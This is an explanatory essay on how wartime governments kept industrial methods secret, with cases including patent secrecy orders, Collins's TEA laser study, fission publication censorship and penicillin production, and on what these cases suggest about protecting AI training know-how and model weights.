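# Wartime secrecy over industrial production methods and its lessons for protecting AI training know-how

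## Products, processes and know-how

Wartime secrecy over industrial methods is the effort of a government at war to stop other countries from learning how to make something useful in quantity. During the Second World War, governments kept secrets about many products, including penicillin, synthetic rubber and radar. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem, because a few companies know how to train the strongest models, and they and their governments want to keep that knowledge from rivals. A company can lock up a trained model because it is a computer file, but training methods are harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Decades after the war, historians can say who obtained which secrets and what they managed to make with them, but nobody can yet say this about AI.

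What a rival can copy depends on what it gets hold of, and the product alone may not be enough. China is the world's largest maker of ballpoint pens, with an output of some 38 billion a year in 2017, but until then its pen makers imported the steel for the tips. The tiny ball in a tip is easy to make, but the stainless steel socket that holds it, at most 2.3 millimetres across, is hard. China bought more than 1,000 tons of socket steel a year, largely from Japan and Switzerland, for about $15 million (Feng, 2017, *China Steelmaker Finally Puts the Ball in Ballpoint Pen*). Yet any engineer could have bought a pen with an imported tip, cut it open, measured the socket and analysed the metal.

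The state-owned steelmaker Taiyuan Iron & Steel, or TISCO, still needed about five years to match it. TISCO's *New stainless steel material for ball pen tips is successfully developed* mentions about 100 experiments in five rounds and seven technical problems, including how cleanly the steel cuts and how stable its mechanical properties are. An engineer on the project told China Daily (*China develops its own ballpoint pen tips*, 2017) that the breakthrough came from changing the shape of the additives. Instead of adding them as lumps, the usual way, the team cut them into smaller, linear pieces. Probably no one could have learned this by examining a finished pen.

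Some of the delay was probably due to lack of interest. Fifteen million dollars is a small sum for an industry the size of China's, and TISCO sped up after Premier Li Keqiang complained in public about the imports. But TISCO, a leading stainless steel maker with a willing customer and the finished product to examine, still had to find the method by trial and error.

### Four things to hide

A government that wants to keep a rival from making a product can try to hide the product's existence, the principle behind it, the production process, or the skill of running that process.

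Hiding a product's existence matters more than one might think, because a rival who learns that something works also learns that it is worth trying to make. That secret is lost once the product is sold or used on a battlefield.

An invention's principle is the idea that makes it work. In a ballpoint pen, for example, a ball turns in a socket and carries ink to the paper. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this the "operational principle", and *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) collects the passages in which he connected it with patents. On his account, a patent publishes the principle to everyone and forbids anyone except the owner to use it, two functions that would be incompatible for a mere fact of nature. This is a fair bargain in peacetime, but a wartime enemy will read the patent and ignore the prohibition, so governments ordered some inventors to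 keep their applications secret.

The production process is the sequence of materials, equipment, conditions and checks by which a factory turns the principle into goods. It includes the changes a firm made to get from a few laboratory samples to steady output, a step engineers call scale-up. A firm can usually write down most of a process, and a spy can then photograph the documents. Operators add the skill of running the process, such as noticing that a batch is going wrong before the instruments register it, or knowing which of the written tolerances matter.

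One of these can be public while another stays hidden. Scientific journals published the idea behind penicillin years before any government thought of guarding the process. The existence and principle of the pen tip were publicly known, but China lacked the process and the skill to make it. The four also differ in lead time, the period for which the first holder of a method stays ahead before others can use it or an equivalent.

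### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge recorded in patents, papers, drawings, manuals or code. Tacit knowledge is what people have through practice and cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Polanyi, whose best-known statement of it, in *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". He came to it with experience outside philosophy, having worked on industrial research and co-owned several patents before he took a chair of chemistry in Manchester in 1933.

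Polanyi's standard example was the bicycle. A cyclist knows how to keep upright but cannot say how, and may even have an entirely wrong theory of it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) answers the objection that such knowledge must be communicable because people teach skills all the time. It argues that teaching works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell. Polanyi thought this kind of knowledge was common in modern industry. Even making cloth or steel, he wrote, involved a measure of "unspecifiable know-how" on which efficiency and product quality depended.

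He did not think the boundary was fixed, though. Motion studies, in which an observer breaks a worker's movements into elements, can make part of a skill explicit, but never all of it, because the learner still has to find the knack of putting the elements together. So "tacit" covers both knowledge that nobody could write down and knowledge that nobody has yet written down. The difference matters a great deal to anyone guarding a secret, because the second kind can be turned into a document that a rival can steal.

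### The laser that would not work

The sociologist Harry Collins directly observed the difference between having documents and having the ability to build a device. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had built and other laboratories wanted. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and somebody who had made the simplest version before could make another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a laser worked. Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam of a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

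The laser came out of secrecy in stages that match the distinctions above quite closely. It first ran in early 1968, and the Canadians kept it classified for two years. Their inventors had built it despite assurances that the principle could not work, so the announcement itself was informative. Most British physicists learned of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and a more detailed journal article followed in June. From then on the principle was public, and a considerable literature grew up around it.

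Collins interviewed the seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and later the five North American ones from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers of information he traced involved somebody moving for a time. Twice, people described trying and failing to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser.

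One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a laboratory that didn't know rough electrodes would do lost perhaps six months and £2,000. In the 2021 interview, he said that builders who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. Builders who had visited a working laboratory had seen the capacitor raised on a metal frame close to the electrode, and copied that.

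This proves less than people sometimes take from it because, as Collins himself reported, some of the missing knowledge was withheld on purpose. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article always contained enough to show that the work had been done, but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Others admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A failure to build the laser from the literature is therefore evidence partly of tacit knowledge and partly of deliberate withholding, and the study cannot fully separate the two. Collins also granted that a new experimental technique suited his thesis unusually well, and that a laboratory could in principle reinvent the laser without any help. Two laboratories, one British and one French, were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more elaborate version.

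The finding about the sources survives these doubts. Even open and willing laboratories could not always pass the technique on, because they did not know which features of their own apparatus mattered. One inventor admitted to having four theories of how it worked, all contradicting each other. Nobody can codify, or deliberately withhold, a detail they have not noticed. Attempts at copying can bring such details to light. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists repeating one another's experiments and found, in *Replication after Collins*, that the work pushes researchers to reflect on the role of skill and experience.

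### "Know-how" as a legal term

The broad everyday word for all this is know-how, the practical knowledge needed to make something work reliably, whether or not anyone has written it down. The word dates from the 1830s at the latest but became a term of business and law only in the mid-twentieth century. O'Reagan (2014), in *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, shows that its use in American books rose sharply around 1940, with British books following more slowly. One 1976 bibliography lists 4 law articles on know-how from the 1940s, 14 from the 1950s and 113 from the 1960s.

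Courts defined know-how somewhat differently. An American judgment of 1946 described it as knowledge, gained by trial and error and "not capable of precise, separate description", that lets its owner make a product accurately enough to sell. An English judge in 1952 distinguished know-how from confidential information and treated it as the way a skilled man does his job. A 1962 English judgment in a case about Rolls-Royce called it a fund of technical knowledge and experience that a firm may well have recorded in documents and drawings. The broad definition above follows the Rolls-Royce judgment because know-how can be useful to a rival whether or not it was written down.

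The Allies' attempt to take German technology after the war showed many officials and businessmen the limits of written documents. O'Reagan thinks this probably sharpened awareness of the problem, though he sees a much broader trend behind the growing interest in know-how. International firms had to reproduce increasingly complicated processes abroad. American courts were also weakening patents, which gave companies a reason to sell something else. In 1955 the International Chamber of Commerce began a study which concluded that hardly any country protected know-how adequately. By 1979, in a survey of 40 large American companies, a quarter of licences covered only know-how, and another 42 percent combined it with patents.

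Know-how includes more than trade secrets, which are valuable business information that the law protects because the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. American trade secret law forbids competitors to obtain such information by improper means but lets them discover it independently. Much know-how is not secret. What every foreman in an established industry knows can be worth a great deal to a firm or country that has no such foremen, and no secrecy law was ever likely to cover it.

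### Training an AI model

The same distinctions apply to AI, where the product is the model. The kind of model behind a chatbot is, in effect, an enormous formula. It takes in text as numbers, combines these with billions or trillions of numbers of its own, called weights, and produces a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are random too.

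Training makes them useful. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text and checks what probability it gave to the word that really came next. If that probability was 0.25, the penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39; at 0.30 it would have been about 1.20. The computer then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and moves the weight a small step the better way:

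new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the penalty

Developers choose a learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. A rate that is too large makes the model worse, and one that is too small wastes time and money. Developers repeat these steps over trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Later stages adjust the same weights with other material, such as examples of good answers, or tasks on which a grader scores the model's attempts.

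When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file, the software to run it and enough chips has the working model. In one respect this makes weights more dangerous to lose than any pen or drug, because a thief can copy the file without limit and never has to learn to manufacture anything. But the file also resembles the imported pen tip. It contains the result of training, and the holder cannot simply read from it which texts the developer kept or discarded, how it set the learning rate, or what its engineers did when the penalty suddenly shot up. Those methods, settings, data practices and judgements are the training know-how.

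*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, covers the most valuable part of AI training know-how, the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Unlike weights, these generally do not exist as one digital object. They are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people, and some can leak in a brief conversation or from a screen that a visitor happens to see. RAND considers them harder to protect than weights, but does not consider the task hopeless.

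A method can be hard to copy from documents alone. Collins's physicists had articles, reports and in some cases the equations, but they could not build the laser until they had dealt with people who had already built one. RAND worries about secrets that can be given away in a few words. Both can be true, because the value of a short tip depends on how far the recipient has got. "Shorten the wire" is useless to someone with no laser, but it may save six months for someone whose finished laser will not fire.

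## How wartime governments kept industrial methods secret

In the wartime United States, patent examiners, the armed services, research agencies, factory owners and journal editors each controlled one route by which knowledge could get out, and no single office decided what to keep secret. Their powers differed a good deal. To see how these controls worked together, suppose that a small American chemical firm with no government contracts had discovered how to make a new synthetic resin and applied for a patent at the start of 1942.

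### From patent application to secrecy order

In peacetime the US Patent Office published the patents it granted. In July 1940, soon after the fall of France, Congress revived a secrecy programme from the First World War. The new law let the Patent Office issue secrecy orders, which forbade inventors to disclose the content of their applications, and withhold patents for as long as disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, by the economist Daniel Gross (2022), reconstructs how officials used this power.

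The resin application would go first to the head of one of 65 examining divisions. If he thought it bore on national defence, he passed it to a special War Division, where technical staff from four agencies read it. One was the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid firms and universities to do military research. A reviewer from another, the War Production Board, said he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the information could help the enemy. Reviewers had more than a quarter of the applications filed in the class for synthetic resins and rubbers between 1939 and 1945 made secret, and 62 percent in the peak year.

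The firm then got a standard letter forbidding disclosure and suggesting that it offer the invention to the government. It had no right of appeal. From 1941 the penalty for disclosure was up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, on top of losing the patent. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. Lifting an order took two to six months. One official admitted in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe". Army lawyers counted 11,182 orders by mid-June 1945, roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed during the war.

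Patent secrecy orders covered only methods that inventors tried to patent, not those that firms kept to themselves. Even the applications they covered probably left out much of the know-how, since inventors and their attorneys have good reason to disclose as little as they can. An order could also endanger a firm's patent rights abroad. The National Cash Register company risked losing its British rights unless it pursued an application in Britain, which the American order forbade.

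### Contracts, workers and visitors

The army could not use a resin if its inventor was forbidden to discuss it with anybody, so the inventor's firm could offer the invention to the government and seek payment for its use if a patent eventually followed. If an agency accepted, the work came under the government's classification rules as well, and the Espionage Act of 1917 made it a crime to pass defence information to people not entitled to it.

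To produce the resin in quantity, the firm would have to tell suppliers and engineers how it was made, which required a change to the secrecy order. According to a 1942 OSRD memorandum quoted by Gross, the applicant had to give the purpose of the disclosure and vouch for the "reliability and integrity" of the people it wanted to tell. At this step the Patent Office relied largely on the firm's judgement of its partners.

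A working plant is harder to protect than a patent application, because a knowledgeable visitor can learn from the layout and the way operators handle a batch. Collins's laser builders, for example, learned where to put the capacitor by looking. Guards could turn strangers away, but they had to admit the customer's inspectors, and some customers were foreign. Under Lend-Lease, the programme by which the United States supplied its allies, American factories made equipment for the Soviet Union, and the Soviet purchasing commission sent its own people to inspect it.

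*Memorandum by Mr. Auguste Richard of the Office of Wartime Economic Affairs*, a 1944 State Department document, reviewed what the Soviet Union had learned. It divided technical information into three kinds: research and development, industrial "knowhow", and information on operating, servicing and repairing equipment. The Office of Scientific Research and Development had given the Soviets no research except in medicine. The two countries did not exchange patents, because Richard thought the Soviet patent system made a fair exchange impossible. But the United States had been "increasingly liberal" with know-how and operating information in 1943 and 1944.

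The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set the policy for releases to the Soviet Union. One of their subcommittees listed what could be released, and the services, mostly the War Department, handed it over. The lists covered everything unclassified or "restricted", the lowest class. They also covered confidential, secret and top secret equipment if it was "intended to assist the Soviets to kill Germans" or for use from Soviet bases. A civilian agency, the Foreign Economic Administration, handled non-military processes. Its one major transfer was the full plans for six refineries making high-octane petrol. The government paid the American owners for wartime use only, on the understanding that Moscow would respect their rights after the war. An attempt to swap synthetic rubber methods failed.

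So the United States withheld its research but shared know-how fairly freely, which is odd if know-how is what a rival finds hardest to get. This was probably because an ally fighting Germany needed to run and repair its equipment at once and could do little with a research report. Richard also admitted that Soviet engineers and inspectors had "rather free access" to the plants making their equipment, and he had no doubt that they had picked up a great deal "of which no U.S. Government agency has any record". Yet he concluded that disclosures of industrial technology had not been complete enough to seriously weaken America's trading position. He may have been right, but he could not have known, since by his own account the government had no record of much of what the visitors learned.

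### Journals, and what their silence gave away

A secrecy order covered only one patent application, so it did not stop another scientist from publishing a similar result or a reporter from writing about it. From December 1941, a new Office of Censorship checked messages entering and leaving the United States, and newspapers and radio stations voluntarily followed its code. American physicists had started censoring their own journals well before that, without any government order.

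In the mid-1930s the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard patented his ideas for a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles released by one atomic nucleus set off the next, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In early 1939, after German chemists had split uranium, he tried to organise a wider secrecy agreement. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to fix the date of a discovery, but editors would not print them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart pieced this plan together from letters and telegrams.

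Leading British physicists agreed to the pact, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not. The French had seen American press reports suggesting that the secret was already out, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact pushed by two refugees. They also needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each splitting nucleus released between three and four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction plausible. The true figure is about 2.5. Physicists in Britain and Germany read the paper and warned their governments, and both countries began official research.

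After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on nuclear fission, while Americans kept publishing. As late as April 1940, the only advice Szilard could get from the American government's uranium committee was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. He had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. The editor of the Physical Review, John Tate (1940), confirmed by letter that the manuscript would stay in his office until Szilard released it.

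In spring 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the National Research Council to set up a censorship committee. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Henry Smyth's official American account of the bomb project, describes how it worked. Editors sent Breit uranium papers they were unsure about printing, he circulated them to five colleagues, and he then told the editors whether to publish them. The committee had no legal power, and Breit offered authors eventual publication with the original date. Smyth thought the arrangement very successful, but it started too late to stop one important paper. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists reported in the *Physical Review* that they had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They published because they had not seen its connection with nuclear weapons. A few weeks earlier Leo Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist,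 to hold back a paper predicting the remaining steps. In 1943 officials also embargoed publications on penicillin.

A reader who knows a field can notice when its papers stop appearing. In 1940, Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist in Leningrad, and a colleague reported in the Physical Review their discovery that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. The science bookseller Ptak remarks that this important paper then became almost invisible. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flyorov was a serving lieutenant in 1942 when he came across recent foreign journals and found nothing in them on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western physicists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to do the same.

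Popular accounts probably give Flyorov's letter too much credit for starting the Soviet bomb project. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the Leningrad institute's part in the project, confirm that open uranium papers disappeared from the middle of 1940 but say that the fate of Flyorov's original letters is unclear. According to Nauka-Pobeda, only two recipients of his several letters, the government's science commissioner and the physicist Igor Kurchatov, are known to have confirmed receiving theirs. Moscow also had better evidence from a spy, who passed on a British government report in October 1941 concluding that 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb, as the historian David Holloway points out in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942,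 after intelligence about German work had arrived by another route.

Still, Flyorov drew the right conclusion from journals that anyone could read. Americans did not need his expertise, because TIME reported during the war that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret. It added that so little open research remained that the Physical Review now came out monthly instead of twice a month. Breit's committee could have hidden the gap only by keeping up a supply of harmless papers, and few physicists were left to write them. Smyth says that war work absorbed so many physicists that the number of papers sent to the committee fell almost to nothing. Censorship therefore caused only part of the silence.

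### Compartmentalization

The uranium physicists also quarrelled over what to withhold, and one result was that they kept a useful fact from an ally. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, found that carbon absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, and by Szilard's account he "really lost his temper". George Pegram, the senior physicist who had settled earlier disputes between them, eventually asked Fermi to keep the figure secret.

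German physicists later measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, though the German project had other weaknesses, and Holloway describes it as divided and not very eager. The French team, which had escaped to England, was also committed to heavy water, and the British followed its lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart believes Fermi's figure could have changed their approach too.

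Compartmentalization means giving each person only the knowledge their work needs, which limits what any one spy or careless talker can give away. But somebody must decide in advance what each person's work needs, and often can't know. When Pegram made his decision, the French physicists had probably not yet left for England. AI companies that restrict which staff can see which methods have to make the same kind of guess.

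Compartmentalization became formal as the American bomb project grew. In the autumn of 1941 President Roosevelt agreed to limit discussion of general policy to six people, including himself. General Leslie Groves, who later ran the project, restricted the sharing of information between its laboratories, with very few exceptions. Separation sometimes helped, as when leaders of the American programme saw the British report in 1941 but did not give it to the committee of American scientists reviewing the same question. Because the two groups worked independently, their agreement that a bomb was possible was more convincing.

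Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic project, received stolen British and American documents but could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Holloway says that many of them believed another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and that Kurchatov gained a reputation for scientific intuition when his insights often came from intelligence reports. Some of his colleagues thought for decades that they had worked everything out themselves, and it was awkward when they learned otherwise. Such secrecy also makes technical work harder, because scientists who do not know where a number came from cannot easily judge how far to trust it.

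### Lifting the orders, and what they had done

Thousands of inventions came out of secrecy in late 1945. On 30 August the new Patent Commissioner, Casper Ooms, met with the agencies to discuss ending the secrecy orders quickly. The War Department wanted some to continue, so the agencies got 90 days to list exceptions, and the rest lapsed on 30 November. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions, and two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000. The journals took longer to release the physics papers they had withheld. APS News (2024) reprints a letter of March 1946 in which Tate sent those papers off for publication and warned that they might bring criticism.

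This sudden release let Gross measure the effects of secrecy. He matched wartime records to nearly 2.5 million patents and identified 8,475 applications that had been kept secret, about three quarters of all such applications. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents mostly stayed secret after 1945. Reviewers had picked out the more important inventions, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would mislead. But nearly all the orders ended together, so an application from 1940 had usually spent years in secrecy and one from 1945 only months. Gross could therefore compare early applications with late ones, measuring each against open patents of the same class and year.

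He first asked whether the secrecy orders had kept technology out of view. He took word stems that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945 and tracked them in the text of other patents and in Google's scanned books. Until 1945, stems from secret patents were no more common than stems from open ones. Then their use jumped and stayed high. In the books, he found no such jump for stems from applications that officials had reviewed but left open.

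That is good evidence that the methods stayed out of print, but weak evidence that they stayed out of enemy or Soviet hands, because a spy's report or a conversation on a factory floor would not show up in Google Books. It also doesn't separate the effect of the patent orders from that of other wartime censorship, which ended at about the same time.

Gross also found signs that secrecy held back later inventions. Among firms that were not OSRD contractors, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by a later patent than one filed in 1940. The gap appears in citations from patents filed three to four years later and then fades, which he interprets as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Contractors' patents showed no such effect, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. The citation record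 begins in 1947, so it misses some early follow-on work, but Gross got similar results when he measured the spread of new words.

The catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the company with the most secrecy orders, offer some evidence of how secrecy affected sales. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. This evidence covers only one company, and another firm may have sold a product that did the same job.

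The orders also made firms less likely to patent in the affected fields after the war. If all of a firm's wartime applications in a field had become secret, its chance of patenting there in 1946–50 fell by about 27 percentage points more than that of a firm with hardly any secret applications. For small firms the gap was 67 points, and some of the effect lasted until 1960. The orders again had no clear effect on contractors. The resin firm was small and had no government customer, so it would have been among those hit hardest.

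Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped telling the Patent Office. Gross cannot rule that out, but he thinks research probably fell, because a switch to trade secrets alone should have shown up most in large firms. At the August 1945 meeting, officials who ran the programme worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work. Congress still created one through the Invention Secrecy Act, which became law in February 1952. Under the Act, orders lapsed after a year unless an agency renewed them, and inventors gained a right of appeal.

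## Penicillin: a published idea and a guarded process

Patent secrecy orders could do little to protect penicillin. Its discoverer had described it in a journal in 1929, and neither British nor American law let anyone patent the drug itself. The Allies could still guard the production process, and they tried to from 1943, even as newspapers and radio reported what the drug could do. Researchers in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Japan tried to make it from what they could read or overhear. Their attempts are a fairly good test of what a rival can do with a published idea but no access to the factory.

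### From London to Peoria

Penicillin, a substance that certain moulds release into the liquid they grow in, kills many of the bacteria that infect wounds. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed its effect in 1928 and published a description the next year. He also reported that one of the other moulds he tested made a similar substance, so a careful reader could tell that his strain might not be the only source. *The Development of Penicillin in the Netherlands 1940-1950* (Burns, 2005) traces who read what afterwards.

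In 1932 a team under the biochemist Harold Raistrick moved the active substance from the mould's broth into ether, lost most of it when they evaporated the ether, and gave up. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's group at Oxford got further, reporting in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, in August 1940 that penicillin could save mice from otherwise fatal infections. A second paper, in August 1941, explained in detail how to grow the mould, extract and purify the drug, and measure its strength. Florey had worried that Germans would copy the work, but he went ahead after the head of Britain's Medical Research Council told him his fears were unfounded.

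The Oxford team grew its mould in stacks of shallow ceramic vessels, and British drug firms had too few people and too much other war work to do much better. So in July 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States. Heatley, afraid that somebody might steal a vial, suggested smearing the mould on their coats. But a group at Columbia University had been growing Fleming's strain since September 1940, using a culture from an American bacteriologist who had worked on it in the 1930s.

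Within four days, Florey's American friends had planned his route to the Department of Agriculture's new laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, where Robert Coghill's fermentation division began working on the problem.

### Growing a mould in a tank

The mould needs air, and left alone it grows as a thin film on top of a liquid, so making more penicillin this way takes more surface and therefore more bottles. The Connaught Laboratories in Toronto built such a plant in an old seminary. Every day its workers filled, plugged, sterilised and seeded 30,000 bottles, laid them on their sides in rooms kept at 24°C, and emptied and washed the ones that were ready. Each bottle held 150 cubic centimetres, so a day's work produced about 4,500 litres of broth.

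In the autumn of 1943 the New York chemical firm Pfizer built a single tank that held 7,000 gallons (about 26,500 litres), as much liquid as 175,000 of Toronto's bottles. The mould in such a tank grows throughout the liquid. Engineers call this deep fermentation, or submerged culture, and every step gets harder as the tank gets bigger.

A producer first needs a strain that yields well when submerged. Peoria's microbiologists tested many moulds and found that strains of *Penicillium chrysogenum* often did better than Fleming's species, *Penicillium notatum*. The best-known strain came from a rotten melon in a Peoria market, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* (2020). An outsider could have guessed the species. In November 1942 L.H.C. Perquin, a microbiologist in occupied Delft, wrote from pre-war papers alone that he "would certainly use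 P. chrysogenum". But the species contains many strains, and he could not have learned from published work which one to look for.

The mould then needs food. The published recipe, Czapek-Dox medium, was little more than sugar and salts. The Peoria chemists added corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of the maize industry, and yields rose so much that Coghill thought this was possibly the greatest factor in making commercial production feasible. Researchers learned only later that the liquor supplies building blocks for the penicillin molecule. The chemists had come from a division of the Department that worked on farm waste, so they were unusually likely to try it.

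The mould also needs air pumped through the tank, or it suffocates. A flask needs a trickle, but a large tank needs a steady stream for days, and all of it must be sterile. Some bacteria make penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin. One such bacterium could spoil 150 cubic centimetres in a Toronto bottle, or the whole batch in Pfizer's tank. The pipes, valves and stirrer also had to be sterile and stay sterile.

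A stirrer breaks up the bubbles and spreads them, but stirring too hard tears the mould apart. Air and stirring also whip the broth into foam, which can carry the mould out of the tank. Producers added anti-foaming agents, which caused other problems. Toronto's chemists used one, caprylic alcohol, while processing their first batch, which came out smelling strongly of goats and had to be reprocessed.

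The last step, extraction, is difficult because the broth contains very little penicillin and the drug breaks down easily. Raistrick had failed at this step, and the Oxford group solved it by moving the drug from the broth into a solvent and then back into clean water (Short, 2021, *Antibacterial Warfare*). Freeze-drying then made the drug stable. Toronto needed four large milk separators and twenty tons of refrigeration to do on an industrial scale what Heatley had done with improvised glassware.

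Much of this was in print before the war. Bud (2011), in *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics*, shows that chemists in several countries had spent two decades growing moulds to make citric and gluconic acid, which industry used in food and cleaning products. At Pfizer, James Currie tried making citric acid in deep tanks, could not get them to work well and settled for shallow trays. There was reason to be pessimistic about deep tanks, since a German paper of 1930 reported that submerged mould turned only 19 percent of its sugar into acid in 40 days, compared with 90 percent in a shallow layer.

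Perquin and his professor at Delft, Albert Jan Kluyver, published a better method in 1933. They blew air in from below, and the mould grew as small balls that gave reproducible results. In 1934, Department of Agriculture chemists, several of whom later worked at Peoria, published a method for making gluconic acid under raised air pressure. A Pfizer patent application of 1931 had already described a powerful stirrer and vigorous aeration in vessels of about one litre.

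The extraction method, the principle of tank fermentation and the likely species of mould were public, but the melon strain, the corn steep liquor and the experience of keeping thousands of gallons sterile were not.

### Pooling, and what it produced

Florey's visit led the American government to organise something that competing drug firms would hardly have done in peacetime. Alfred Newton Richards, who chaired the government's Committee on Medical Research, spent months trying to persuade them that growing penicillin was worth the money. Peoria's high yields, released in December 1941, largely overcame their resistance. Merck committed itself first, and Squibb, Pfizer and Abbott followed. In 1943 the War Production Board took over. It looked into more than 175 companies, chose 22, and set a target of 200 billion units a month. (Oxford had defined the unit by the drug's effect on a plate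 of bacteria, because nobody yet had a pure sample to weigh.)

Government laboratories and firms inside this circle shared results. Coghill said in April 1944 that the many reports on the work were "Restricted" and that outsiders could get them only from Richards. He was sure that centres working alone could not have got so far.

In 1941 Florey hoped that American firms would make him 10,000 litres of broth, which would have contained at most 5 million units of penicillin. At the end of 1942, American stocks were enough to treat about 100 patients. By October 1943 weekly output had risen from two billion units to nine billion, enough to keep roughly 6,400 patients on the 200,000 units a day that Australian army doctors used in their trials.

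In 1944 there was enough penicillin for all the Allied armed forces. Short adds that monthly output at the start of 1945 was 40 to 50 times what it had been when the programme began. There was almost no penicillin in 1941 or 1942, so the comparison is probably with some point in 1943.

### The embargo and the publicity

Historians disagree about when the secrecy began and what it covered. Komatsu (2018), in *Technology and Culture in the Case of the Development of Penicillin*, says Britain and the United States made the work a state secret in 1942. Burns dates the embargo on publication to June 1943 and quotes an earlier historian who held that it stopped papers on production and chemistry from leaving the two countries until January 1946. Bio Based Press' *Chemistry vs. bacteria, # 26. Penicillin development outside the US and UK* describes an embargo on all news of penicillin.

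The restriction can't have covered all news about penicillin. *Time* ran articles on the drug in February and August 1943, and *Newsweek* then ran one on the public competing with the army for a "miracle drug". British and American journals printed more about penicillin after June 1943 than before it, including Florey's results from the North African battlefields. A restriction on production and chemistry is much more plausible, since most of what Burns lists from these months is clinical papers.

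Radio reached further than print because it crossed borders. The BBC first devoted a broadcast to penicillin in September 1942. Shama found in *Auntibiotics* that its surviving scripts contain a fair amount of technical detail and show no sign of censorship. Florey was furious about a dramatised programme that autumn, partly because it credited the wrong people and partly because it advertised a drug that nobody could buy. He had received "a flood of pathetic letters" from as far away as Western Australia.

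Governments had reasons to allow press coverage of penicillin. The drug was welcome news in wartime, and it was advertised on posters with the promise that it would bring wounded soldiers home. Coverage was also needed to explain why civilians could not have any. Shama (2015), in *The role of the media in influencing public attitudes to penicillin*, describes how the press in both countries took up the idea of homemade penicillin, which never treated many people but may have eased civilians' frustration. The publicity revealed that the drug worked, which is the first secret a rival needs.

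### The synthesis programme

The Allies also kept secret their work on making penicillin without fermentation tanks. Chemists in both countries hoped to build the molecule from ordinary chemicals, as German firms already did with the sulphonamides, the standard drugs against bacterial infection. They had good reason to try, because fermentation gave low yields of an impure product, and even in April 1944 a pound of pure penicillin cost about $45,000 to make.

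But the chemists first had to work out the molecule's structure. In late 1943 Chain and Edward Abraham proposed one built around a ring of four atoms. Merck's chemists could not confirm it, and the British and American moulds turned out to make slightly different penicillins. Oxford crystallographers determined the structure in early 1945 by scattering X-rays off crystals. By December nobody had a practical synthesis, and the American government withdrew its support. John Sheehan, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed the first full synthesis in 1957.

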